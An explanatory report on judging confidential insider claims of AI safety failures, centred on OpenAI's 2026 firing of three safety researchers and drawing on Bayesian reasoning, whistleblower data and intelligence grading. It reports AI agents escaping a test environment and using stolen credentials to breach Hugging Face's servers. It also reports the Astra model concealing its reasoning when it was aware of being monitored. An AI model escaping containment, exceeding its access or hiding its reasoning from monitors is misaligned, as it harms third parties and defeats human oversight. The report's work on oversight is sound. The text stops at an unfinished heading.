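# Evaluating Insider AI Safety Claims That Cannot Be Made Public

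## What a confidential safety claim is and who has to judge it

A confidential safety claim is an insider's allegation that an AI company has failed at safety, based on evidence that cannot be made public. The evidence may contain trade secrets, technical detail that would help an attacker, classified material, or clues to the insider's identity. An insider is a current or former employee, a contractor, or an outside evaluator working within the company, who knows things about it that the public does not. Regulators, company boards and the public all judge such claims, but they have very unequal access to the facts.

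### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) recounts how a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a testing ground, then used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate.

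OpenAI has given only a brief account of the firings. On the day they happened, it said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work depends on. A week later, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the company described a pattern of misconduct with several violations but gave no specifics and drew no link to METR. It told NPR, in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that the mishandling went beyond the work with an outside evaluator, which suggests that this work was part of the complaint. OpenAI denies that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

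The researchers answered on 8 October with a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that they never believed their dealings with outsiders went beyond the mandates of their jobs. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, but the letter says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang's case concerns an executive's email account, which she could access for recruiting work. She asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

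Later in the month, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), summarising Wall Street Journal reporting, traced the inquiry to a September press article about Astra, a new OpenAI model. The article described a design that made the model's reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI suspected a leak, and its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing design details to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. The letter denies that they were the article's source and adds that the article damaged their own work.

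OpenAI has not published the rules it relied on, the dates of the alleged breaches or the findings of its investigation. The researchers' letter does not reproduce any of their messages or the documents they shared. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Signal chats had disappearing messages switched on, so some of the messages may no longer exist.

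The dispute is narrower than the headlines suggest. OpenAI says its policies were clear. The letter says that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, that the company was still writing its internal policies during the work, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they then stood. Comparing a dated copy of the policy with what Korbak sent to METR would largely settle his case. Wang's should be even easier to settle, because there should be an IT request, a mailbox log and a message to the executive. OpenAI holds the systems that would contain all of these records. The Greenblatt chats are harder to judge. He worked at Redwood Research, and OpenAI had let Redwood researchers examine internal records of the hack, so contact with him proves little without the content of the chats.

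One unresolved dispute is weak evidence about another, so precedent may not help an outsider much. In 2024 OpenAI fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said that the document was a harmless brainstorm, and that the company had told him it fired him rather than warning him because of a security memo. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi judged that this looked like retaliation, if Aschenbrenner's statements were true.

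On 29 October, four weeks after the firings, twenty House Democrats led by Representative Greg Casar sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. They wanted to know what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal.

### Why the evidence is secret, and who can release it

The dispute mixes a claim about employment (OpenAI fired people for their safety work) with a claim about safety (people are losing the ability to monitor advanced models). Only the safety claim can be a confidential safety claim in the sense defined above, and then only where its evidence really has to stay hidden. A person who could publish the proof and chooses not to has simply made an unsupported claim. The party that calls something secret is often the party it would embarrass, so it matters what the secrecy protects and who could end it. Under US law, in outline:

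| Reason for secrecy | Who can lift it |
|---|---|
| Trade secrets | The company that owns them. A court can also order disclosure, usually to a restricted set of readers. |
| Dangerous technical detail | Nobody, by consent alone, because publication itself does the harm. A repair can remove the danger. |
| Classified material | The agency that classified it, or a higher authority in the same government. |
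| Legal privilege | The client. For a company's lawyers that is the company, acting through its managers and board. |
| The reporter's identity | The reporter, although a court can sometimes force disclosure. |

The accused organisation can decide whether to release material protected as a trade secret or by legal privilege, but both protections have limits. US law shields an employee who gives a trade secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected crime or other breach of law, so a regulator may read material that cannot be published. Privilege covers communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts. If lawyers ran OpenAI's investigation of the three, their report may be privileged, but the mailbox logs would not become privileged because a lawyer had read them.

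Dangerous detail is different because it can stop being dangerous. A company can safely describe a vulnerability in its test environment once engineers have fixed it. A recipe for a weapon stays dangerous, so evidence that contains one may never become public. Neither the company nor the insider may release classified material, even if both want to.

Protecting a reporter's identity often means keeping related details secret too. If four people attended a meeting, quoting what one of them heard there nearly identifies the source. The three OpenAI researchers have given their names, so this reason for secrecy no longer applies to them. The concern about revealing model designs remains, and it is up to OpenAI to waive it.

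### What a claim alleges, and what would settle it

Insiders' claims come in at least four kinds, and the evidence that settles one may be useless for another.

Logs can settle claims that an event happened, and sometimes the useful logs belong to someone outside the AI company. Hugging Face could examine its own servers, and OpenAI disclosed the breach only after Hugging Face had announced it, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026). The article, a commentary by people who help AI whistleblowers and so have a stake in the matter, adds that outside investigators uncovered another incident that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks. Events that affect people or systems outside the company leave evidence there, but when a model misbehaves in an internal test, the company may hold all the evidence.

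A claim that a safeguard is missing is harder to check, since the insider has to show an absence. The House Democrats' letter, citing the New York Times, says that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. Records of which test runs had a monitor attached, and what it flagged, would settle most of this. It would also help to test the safeguard on something it ought to catch. OpenAI did something similar when it replayed the incident through its new monitors, which it said flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This lends the employees' warning some weight, because it suggests that better monitoring would have given more than a day's warning. But the company ran the replay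 itself, on an incident it already understood, and the result doesn't show what the tools available at the time would have caught.

Other claims are that a record or public statement is false. To assess one, the judge needs the statement, internal documents from the same date, and some evidence of what the speaker knew. For example, the researchers say OpenAI's denial that the firings were about speaking out is false. To test the denial, an investigator would want to see the messages between the people who made the decision and to know how OpenAI had treated other staff who did the same things. Omissions are harder to judge. The lawmakers complain that OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter left out the two employees' warnings. OpenAI may have concealed the warnings, or the drafters may not have known about them or may have read the question narrowly.

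In the last kind of claim, an insider alleges that a company is ignoring a future risk. The obvious example concerns OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AI companies monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works towards an answer, and safety staff call a model "monitorable" when this reliably reveals what the model is doing. According to a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), OpenAI disclosed when it launched Astra on 3 September that the model was "less monitorable" and showed signs of concealing its thinking when it was aware of being monitored. The company has therefore conceded the factual part of the claim. Memos and minutes could show whether executives weighed the warnings, but not whether the forecast is right. For that, a judge depends on experts, who may well disagree. The absence of harm so far doesn't refute the claim.

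### What each judge can see, compel and decide

A regulator can demand records and testimony within the limits of its statute, and can usually read trade secrets in confidence. It decides whether a company broke a rule, and it may order a remedy or impose a penalty. That decision doesn't cover some claims about future risk, because a company can take reckless risks without breaking any rule.

Legislators have some of the same power, but only through committees. When the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked OpenAI for documents on directors' conflicts of interest, it cited its authority to investigate "any matter" at "any time", and a committee can back a request with a subpoena. Individual members can only ask. In August 2026, Rep. Casar and dozens of other members demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security incidents. OpenAI replied without releasing the logs they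 had requested, according to Rep. Casar's office (2026). Casar could do little more than send a follow-up letter calling the company's unwillingness "deeply concerning" and setting a new deadline.

Judged by its formal powers, the board is the best placed of the three. Directors can call for almost any company record, order staff to cooperate, waive privilege, stop a project and replace the chief executive, but they cannot compel an outsider such as Greenblatt to hand over his phone. A larger problem is that most of what they know reaches them through the managers whose conduct is in question. A finding against the company may also seriously harm both the company and the directors themselves. Directors do sometimes have direct knowledge. The letter says that Balesni did his cross-company work on monitorability in discussion with board members and top executives, so the board could check that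 part of his story by asking its own members.

Members of the public see only what others publish and cannot compel disclosure, but they still decide whether to use a product, take a job, buy shares, or vote for somebody who promises stricter law. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is slightly overstated, because Hugging Face and outside investigators exposed some of them, but it is true of anything that leaves no trace outside the company. To judge claims about such matters, the public needs a trusted intermediary, a person or body that sees the confidential evidence and reports a conclusion to people who cannot see it. METR did this for the Hugging Face incident.

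### Protecting a reporter and believing a report

The House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. He could make that promise without believing any whistleblower's claim. Protection depends on whether the person was honest, had reasonable grounds, and took the concern to somebody entitled to hear it, while belief depends on the evidence about the failure itself. An engineer who misreads a log and reports it to a regulator in good faith deserves protection despite being wrong, whereas one who posts a model's full design online may have no protection, even if they are right about the danger.

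Protection also has to begin before anyone knows whether the report is true, because an investigator needs the reporter still working there and able to point to the right file. Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

Companies have a fair objection to blanket promises, which could let staff leak secrets and claim they did it for safety. OpenAI had particular reason to worry about leaks, since the dispute came within weeks of the arrest of one of its engineers, who was accused of bugging an executive meeting room. The sensible answer is to protect defined routes for raising concerns and leave other disclosures to the ordinary rules. The researchers recommend something similar when they urge OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR "strongly" agreed with their recommendations.

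OpenAI could prove every violation it alleges without making Astra any easier to monitor. Proof of retaliation against the researchers wouldn't be enough to show they were right about the risk, because companies can also punish critics who are mistaken.

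## How far an unverified report should move a judgment

Regulators, boards and the public often have to react to a confidential safety claim before anyone has checked it. A sensible reaction depends on how likely the alleged failure was before the report arrived, and on how much more often such reports come from companies that have the failure than from companies that don't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines the two.

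### The arithmetic of one report

The rule is simplest in odds. A probability of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, and the rule reads:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that 5% of comparable AI companies test new models without working monitors (the prior). Suppose also that an insider would report this failure at 30% of the companies that have it, and that somebody would make the same report through error or malice at 2% of the companies that don't. The likelihood ratio is then 30 divided by 2, or 15. Multiplying the prior odds of 1:19 by 15 gives odds of 15:19, or a probability of about 44% (the posterior).

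Counting companies gives the same answer. Of 10,000 companies, 500 have the failure, and 150 of those produce a report. The 9,500 sound companies produce 190 reports. So 150 of the 340 reports are true, and the false ones outnumber them only because sound companies are so much more common. A report therefore raises the probability of failure nearly ninefold, from 5% to about 44%, which is too large a change to dismiss as unproven but not enough to treat the failure as established.

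These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI companies. The answer moves a lot when they change:

| Prior | Likelihood ratio 3 | Likelihood ratio 15 | Likelihood ratio 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 13% | 23% |
| 5% | 14% | 44% | 61% |
| 20% | 43% | 79% | 88% |

The rate of false reports is the least reliable input, because it is so low that a small error in it changes the likelihood ratio a lot. If 10% of sound companies would produce such a report, rather than 2%, the ratio drops from 15 to 3. The 30% figure for true reports is also uncertain, since fear of retaliation prevents some people from reporting real problems. A judge who can't defend a single figure can still try a range and see whether the decision changes.

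### When a second report counts

A second independent report of the same strength multiplies the odds by 15 again, raising them to 225 to 19, or a probability of about 92%. Two reports are independent if, once we know whether the failure is real, receiving the first doesn't change how likely we are to receive the second. Reports from two engineers who examined separate logs come close to meeting this condition. If both engineers were misled by the same faulty dashboard, their reports would not be independent even if they had never met, because one error would produce both.

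If the second person merely repeats what the first one said, the repetition is equally likely whether the first person was right or wrong. Its likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability that the failure is real stays at 44%. Many real cases fall between mere repetition and independent confirmation. Suppose that, after a first report, a second follows 60% of the time if the failure is real and 30% of the time if it isn't, because colleagues talk. The second report then has a likelihood ratio of 2, and the probability rises to only 61%.

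The claim that OpenAI failed to monitor its newest models during testing shows how to count independent reports. The House Democrats' letter relied on the New York Times for its account of two employees who had warned executives. Unless the lawmakers also spoke to the employees, their official letter adds no evidence to the newspaper's story. The two employees might count as nearly two reports if each saw the gaps in monitoring first-hand, or as little more than one if not.

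### How sure a judge needs to be

Whether 44% is enough depends on what the judge would do about it. Acting makes sense when:

probability of the failure > cost of acting ÷ loss that acting averts

Suppose the failure would cause a loss of 50 units, an inquiry a loss of 1, and halting the project a loss of 30. The inquiry is worthwhile if the probability of failure is above 1/50, or 2%, and the halt only if it is above 30/50, or 60%. If the probability is 44% given the report, the inquiry is warranted but the halt is not, because halting would save 22 units on average and lose 30.

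Doctors face the same problem. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the higher one, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and act on the result. The thresholds vary with the disease and the treatment. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the examples of malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable because delay can kill, and chemotherapy, which they want to be nearly certain about before giving because it is so toxic.

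Medicine has its own version of the formula. *The threshold model revisited* compares the expected value of treating a patient who may have a disease with that of not treating. The two are equal when the probability of disease is harm ÷ (harm + benefit), where harm is the loss to a healthy patient from treatment and benefit is the gain to a sick one. For a halt, the harm is the 30 units lost if it is needless, and the benefit is the 20 gained if it is needed, which is the 50 averted less the 30 lost by halting. The threshold is therefore 30/(30 + 20), or 60%, the same as in the simple formula.

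The 2% threshold for an inquiry is a little too low, because it assumes that the inquiry always finds a failure if there is one and that fixing it has no downside. If the only possible fix is the halt, each discovery gains 20 units rather than 50, and the threshold rises to 5%. If the inquiry also misses half of real failures, the threshold rises to 10%. The report's 44% is well above all three thresholds.

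An inquiry can be the right first step even when the evidence would justify a halt. If the failure is 92% likely to be real, halting immediately means a loss of 30 units. A quick, reliable inquiry, followed by a halt only if the failure is real, reduces the average loss to 28.7. But if a real failure would do 10 units of damage during the inquiry, the average loss would rise to about 38, and the company should halt at once.

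People who agree on the probability can still disagree about what to do, because they bear different losses. If a company would suffer only 10 of the 50 units and the public would suffer the rest, a company that considered only its own losses would open an inquiry only above 10% and would never accept a loss of 30 to halt. A regulator that counted everyone's losses would keep the original thresholds.

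### What corporate hotlines find

Corporate hotlines offer the largest published record of how insiders' reports turn out. NAVEX, which runs reporting systems for employers, collected 2.37 million reports made in 2025 at 4,052 organisations. According to its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), the median organisation substantiated 44% of the allegations on which it reached a finding. (The 44% in the worked example is unrelated.) The median was 50% for reports from people who gave their names and 34% for anonymous ones.

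The prior in the worked example is the share of companies that have the failure, whether or not anyone has reported it. The 44% substantiation rate is the share of reports that turn out to be true, so it already reflects the fact that somebody reported. Using it as the prior would count the report twice. Multiplying the odds by 15 from there would give 92%, the figure for two independent reports, after only one.

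The rate is a poor guide even as a rough check on the final answer, because the hotline reports mostly don't resemble claims about AI safety. Nearly half concern workplace conduct, and the top industries are retail and health care. Rates also differ widely by subject. Organisations substantiated 83% of reports of an imminent threat to people, animals or property, 69% of those about product quality and safety, 32% of those about discrimination and 16% of those about retaliation. The rate for a single subject can also change sharply. For accounting and auditing, it fell from 61% to 46% in one year. Nuclear regulators' figures on allegations about plant safety are a closer comparison.

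The substantiation rate also depends on how it is defined. NAVEX counts a report as substantiated if it proves even partially correct, which raises the rate. It also leaves out cases closed for insufficient information, and a confidential safety claim is likely to resemble those cases because nobody could get at the evidence. Practice varies between employers too. Among the middle 80% of organisations, substantiation rates ranged from 8% to 83%, and differences in staff honesty can hardly explain all of that variation.

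In most of these cases the employer is investigating itself, so the rate partly depends on whom managers believe. Stubben, Burris and colleagues (2024), in *Not just hearsay and rumor*, analysed more than two million reports made inside publicly traded US companies. Managers were more likely to find a report credible, and to act on it, when the reporter had heard about the problem from someone else than when they had experienced it themselves. Follow-up experiments suggested that this was because managers suspected people with first-hand complaints of self-interest and assumed that only legitimate concerns get passed along. If managers discount eyewitnesses for this reason, some true reports will be recorded as unsubstantiated.

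Taken at face value, the gap between named and anonymous reports means that giving a name roughly doubles the odds of substantiation. Some of the gap probably comes from differences in subject matter. Employers confirmed most reports of imminent threats, only 7% of which were anonymous, but a much smaller share of discrimination reports, 40% of which were anonymous. Some of the gap may also exist because anonymous reporters are hard to question. At the median organisation, only 31% of them returned to the system to follow up. An anonymous AI insider who answers questions through an encrypted channel therefore deserves more credit than the 34% figure alone would justify.

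The number of reports a company receives is no better as a prior. Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, argue that more internal reports indicate that management is trying to get ahead of problems, not necessarily that the company has more of them. An AI company with no complaints on file may have no problems, or its employees may not trust its hotline.

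### Grading the source and the information separately

Intelligence agencies have long had to weigh reports that they can't verify. Many use the Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO later adopted. It gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information:

| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
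| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

The letter grades the source, mainly on how often it has been right before, and the number grades the content on how well it fits what else is known. The two are separate, so a good source can pass on an unlikely rumour (A5) and a known liar can say something that others have confirmed (E1). F and 6 mean that there is no basis for a grade, not that the grade is low. Many confidential safety claims would start out as F6, because the insider has never reported anything before and outsiders have nothing to compare the claim with.

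In practice people find it hard to keep the two grades separate. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, describes an earlier study of a US Army field exercise in which 87% of the ratings gave matching grades on both scales (A1, B2, C3 and so on). B2 alone made up 74%. This doesn't prove that the raters were careless, since reliable sources do tend to send true information. But when nearly three-quarters of reports get the same grade, the grade does little to distinguish them.

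Samet tested this more directly with 37 army captains who were finishing an intelligence course. He gave them one grade of an imaginary report and asked how likely each possible value of the other grade was. If the grades were independent, knowing that the source was graded A would not help predict the number. About a quarter of the captains answered this way, while the rest treated the two grades as highly correlated. The captains also disagreed widely about what probability each grade stood for, although each was fairly consistent. The sample was small, 16 of the captains had never used the code before the course, and Samet had already dropped 12 other people for incoherent answers, so the actual pattern may be less clear. He suggested replacing both grades with a single number for the likelihood that the report is true.

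Later experiments looked at how people read the grades rather than how they assign them. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) asked 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public to rate information that carried various pairs of grades. Both groups took both grades into account. When the grades conflicted, the analysts' answers depended on the wording of the question. They thought an E1 report more likely to be accurate than an A5 report but called the A5 report more trustworthy, even though the question was about the information, not the source. The public also found A5 more trustworthy but showed no clear difference on accuracy. Anyone polling a board or an expert panel about an insider's claim would do better to ask how likely the claim is to be true than how much its members trust it.

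Some mixing of the grades is reasonable. *The Bi-directional Relationship* (2018) reports experiments on how people use a message's content to judge its source's reliability. When a stranger says something absurd, we do have a reason to doubt them. Mixing becomes a problem when someone counts the same fact twice. For example, an investigator might mark a claim "probably true" because the insider is a respected engineer, and a director might then add credit for the engineer's reputation, although the evidence hasn't improved. Writing down the grounds for each grade lets the next reader catch the double counting.

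### Curveball

The best-known case of misjudging an unverified insider's claims is that of Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from him. In October 2002, relying largely on his story, US intelligence agencies told policymakers with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no evidence of the mobile plants, and in May 2004 the CIA formally declared his reports fabricated.

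Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on the mobile plants and three other people had supplied one each, although the agencies had believed that several sources supported the story. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared one of the three a fabricator in May 2002, but it didn't withdraw his report, and analysts kept using it. Another took back his account in 2003. Foreign intelligence services had also judged Curveball's core reporting reliable, but they were assessing the same man's story. When the question is whether a source is lying, many reports from that source are little better evidence than one.

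Analysts also trusted Curveball's account more because they could confirm some of its details. A sceptical CIA officer objected that these details showed only that Curveball had been to the places he described, and that he could have learned some of what he knew from public sources. Someone who had visited the sites and made up the rest would have got the same details right, so confirming them gave a likelihood ratio close to 1.

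One detail of the story could be checked, and satellite images contradicted it by showing a wall across the route his trailers supposedly took. Two foreign services had noticed the wall by 2001, but analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. That explanation could have reconciled the story with almost any picture.

For four years the Germans would not let American intelligence officers question Curveball properly. They said he would refuse to talk to Americans, and at times that he spoke no English. But an American official who met him once, in May 2000, for a medical check on part of his story, found his English excellent. A CIA division chief later recalled that, at a lunch in autumn 2002, a representative of the German service said Curveball might be a fabricator and warned that the service would deny this in public. When the CIA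 finally interviewed him in March 2004, he couldn't explain the wall. Travel records had already shown that he was outside Iraq when, by his account, he was present at a fatal accident during weapons production in 1998.

People protecting an informant may have good reasons to refuse access, so a refusal is not evidence that the informant is lying. But it should limit confidence in the informant's account, since nobody has asked the questions most likely to expose an error. The same holds for an AI insider whom only a lawyer or a journalist has met. Anyone reading their account needs to know who questioned the insider and whether that person understood the technology and saw any documents.

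The claim may also have become stronger as it was passed along. Five senior German intelligence officials told the Los Angeles Times (*How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*) that Curveball had never claimed to make germ weapons or to have seen anyone else make them, and that they had warned the Americans about this. The officials had their own reputations to protect, and their version does not fit easily with American accounts of his story about the accident. A transcript of his original words would have helped settle what he had claimed. The CIA asked for transcripts in January 2003, less than two weeks before Secretary of State Colin Powell used the story at the United Nations.

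The October 2002 estimate described Curveball as a defector the agencies deemed "credible". The word apparently meant that his account was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have thought the agencies were vouching for the man. The Admiralty code is meant to prevent this confusion by rating a source's reliability separately from the credibility of the information.

Curveball is an extreme case, famous because it went so badly, so we can't infer from it how often insiders lie. An AI company employee's claims are also easier to check than those of a defector from a closed dictatorship, if someone can inspect the company's records.

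### What gives a report more or less weight

A feature of a report adds weight only if true reports have it more often than false ones.

| Feature | Adds weight | Takes weight away |
|---|---|---|
| Direct observation | The insider saw the log, the test or the meeting | The insider heard about it from a colleague |
| Checkable detail | A date, file or test run that an investigator can look up | General alarm, or details that are already public |
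| Relevant expertise | The insider works on the system in question | The claim lies outside the insider's field |
| Motive | The insider gains nothing from being believed | A grudge, a reward or a rival employer |
| Record made at the time | A dated email or ticket from before any dispute | An account first written after a dismissal |

A judge shouldn't assign a likelihood ratio to each row and multiply them together, because the rows aren't independent. Someone who works on a system tends to have seen the problem, know the details and have the emails.

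Direct observation deserves more credit than the managers in the hotline study gave it, although they had a point about self-interest. A second-hand report can be misunderstood each time it is passed on, and it may repeat a report already counted. Even a direct observer can lack relevant facts. For example, an engineer can see that a monitor was switched off without knowing whether a second one was running. Claims about future risk depend more on expertise.

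Detail adds most to a report's credibility when the insider takes a risk by giving it. A liar who names a particular test run on a particular evening could be caught if someone looks it up. Until someone does, detail is weak evidence, as Curveball's long, false technical descriptions showed. Confidentiality also damages detail more than any other feature of a report, because insiders often can't publish the details that would let an outsider check a claim. Someone with access to the company's records can restore much of the lost credibility by checking a few of those details in private.

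People can easily allege a motive without being able to establish it. The CIA supposed that Curveball had lied to win asylum in Germany, but in 2011, RFE/RL reported, he said he had made up the story to help bring down Saddam Hussein's regime. A bad motive also weakens a claim less than people tend to think. An employee with a grudge is more likely to make a false report, but also more likely to make a true one that a contented colleague would have kept quiet about, so the likelihood ratio may hardly change. Personal sacrifice is a sign of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong about a model.

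A record made at the time guards against both bad memory and later invention. NAVEX advises that earlier reports help investigators more because memories are fallible, and at the median organisation people report about eight days after the incident. An AI insider may wait months, until after a product launch or a dismissal. If the two OpenAI employees put their warnings about monitoring in writing, the dates would show that they raised the problem before the Hugging Face breach, without the benefit of hindsight. The messages would still not prove that the monitoring was inadequate.

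## How fear of retaliation changes what reports and silence mean

The worked example in the last section assumed that an insider would report missing monitors at 30% of the AI companies that lacked them, and that someone would wrongly report them missing at 2% of the companies that had them. Fear of retaliation can change both figures, and therefore what a judge learns from a report or from silence.

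With those figures, 70% of failing companies produce no report, compared with 98% of sound ones. By Bayes' rule, silence then lowers the probability of failure from 5% to about 3.6%. If insiders felt safe enough to report at 80% of failing companies, silence would lower it to about 1%. If they were so frightened that they reported at only 3%, silence would leave it at about 5%.

Fear can also make the reports that do arrive weaker evidence. If true reports fall to 3% while false ones stay at 2%, the likelihood ratio drops from 15 to 1.5, and a report raises the probability of failure only to about 7%. The ratio stays at 15 if fear deters the same proportion of honest and dishonest reporters, but an outsider rarely knows which is happening.

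### How often whistleblowers suffer for it

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined 30 whistleblowers picked at random from two public lists of notable cases. Between 57% and 67% of them suffered retaliation (the range allows for cases with unclear records), and between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly. At least 43% had feared retaliation before they reported. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on what they said, so protecting whistleblowers from retaliation would not end all silence.

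These figures don't measure the risk facing the next AI insider, because the sample contains only people who spoke up, succeeded and became well known. Retaliation may help make a case famous, which would push the rate up, but people who expected the worst may have kept quiet and so never been counted. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, probably in part because anonymous whistleblowers seldom become famous, and two of those four were later exposed. The cases run from 1978 to 2020, and the median organisation had about 38,000 staff, so few of the whistleblowers can have worked in anything like an AI safety team.

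Expected retaliation deters people from talking. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. Whatever its reasons, colleagues who think it fired them for talking to outsiders will be slower to talk themselves.

### Why acting only on complaints exposes the reporter

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, built a model of how such threats work. It has three players. The principal wants to stop wrongdoing but can't see it, the agent may do wrong, and the monitor knows whether he has. ("Agent" here is the economist's word for someone whose conduct another person oversees. It has nothing to do with AI agents.) In an AI case they might be a regulator, a manager and an engineer. They move in this order:

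1. The regulator commits to two rates: how often she will inspect after a complaint, and how often without one.
2. The manager decides whether to break the rules, and threatens the engineer with a punishment that depends on what he sees afterwards.
3. The engineer, who knows what the manager did, complains or keeps quiet.
4. The regulator inspects or doesn't, at the rates she announced, and the manager carries out his threat if its condition is met.

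Suppose the regulator inspects after 60% of complaints and never otherwise. The manager can't see complaints, but he knows that any inspection means somebody complained. He can threaten to ruin the engineer's career if an inspector ever arrives, and the engineer keeps quiet. No inspector comes, so the manager never has to carry out the threat. The regulator sees no complaints and no retaliation, just as she would at an honest company.

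Now suppose she also inspects 20% of the time when nobody has complained. Keeping quiet no longer protects the engineer from punishment. To carry out his threat, the manager would have to punish an engineer who kept quiet, as he wanted, one time in five. If punishing people does him enough harm, through lost staff or lawsuits, he gives up the threat.

The important quantity is the ratio of the two rates, which Chassang and Padró i Miquel call the information content of intervention. Here it is 60% divided by 20%, or 3. The manager can use it as a likelihood ratio. If he thought there was a 10% chance of a complaint, he would raise that to 25% when the inspector arrived. If the regulator inspected only 1% of the time when there was no complaint, the ratio would be 60 and he would raise it to 87%.

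The regulator can inspect more often without exposing the engineer further. If she raises the inspection rates from 60% and 20% to 90% and 30%, the ratio is still 3 and the manager's suspicion still rises no higher than 25%. But a manager who breaks the rules is now 1.5 times as likely to be inspected. Chassang and Padró i Miquel therefore recommend first lowering the ratio until people are willing to complain, then raising both rates in proportion until complaints fall to an acceptable level.

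The unprompted inspections needn't be very frequent. With Chassang and Padró i Miquel's illustrative payoffs, the best policy is to inspect after 50% of complaints and about 5% of the time when there is no complaint. The ratio between these rates, nearly 10, is just low enough to make threats unprofitable. Real payoffs are unknown, so nobody should copy these rates.

A regulator would also struggle to defend ignoring half of all complaints about dangerous AI systems. She could inspect after every complaint, but to keep inspections three times as likely after a complaint as without one, she would have to inspect in a third of the cases where nobody complained.

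A UK example hints that investigating some firms without waiting for complaints makes people more willing to report. Until 2004, the UK panel that reviewed company accounts investigated only after complaints. A company's auditor is the natural person to complain, so an investigation more or less revealed the auditor as the source. The panel then began examining a number of firms every year regardless of complaints, and complaints rose from an average of 4 a year in 1999–2004 to 50 a year in 2005–2011. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call this an anecdote and accept that it has other possible explanations.

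### What a change in complaints can reveal

Chassang and Padró i Miquel also prove that if the regulator keeps to one pair of rates and knows nothing about the players' motives, any level of complaints is compatible with any amount of wrongdoing. The calculations at the start of this section avoid this problem only by using assumed reporting rates.

She learns more by comparing two pairs of rates that have the same ratio. The monitor's choice depends on that ratio and not on how high the rates are, so an agent who keeps behaving as before will face the same complaints. If complaints change, behaviour must have changed. Suppose 25% of teams produce a complaint at rates of 60% and 20%, and only 15% of similar teams do at 90% and 30%. Then at least 10% of teams were breaking the rules under the lower rates and have stopped under the higher ones.

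Even a ten-point rise in complaints would support the same conclusion. In the model, raising both rates in proportion never increases wrongdoing, and a manager who has stopped misbehaving may no longer bother to silence a hostile colleague.

The model allows for such hostile colleagues. Its general version includes malicious monitors, who would be glad to see an innocent person investigated, and it allows for leaks about who complained. It does assume that:

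- the regulator and the manager both keep to what they have announced;
- the monitor knows the truth, and once an intervention happens is no worse off for having told it;
- the manager controls the monitor with punishments and not with bribes;
- everybody understands the rates and responds to them sensibly.

The regulator holds the ratio fixed because monitors may be malicious. If she lowers it, she protects liars as well as honest reporters, and the extra inspections may burden honest managers so much that they no longer benefit from being honest. Chassang and Padró i Miquel construct a case in which complaints fall from 70% to 30% while wrongdoing rises from zero to 30%, so a regulator who looked only at complaints would wrongly think she was succeeding.

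The comparison also needs many similar teams. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so a regulator could hardly run the experiment across them. A large company might be able to run it across its own teams, if its staff believed the announced rates.

### Hard garbling

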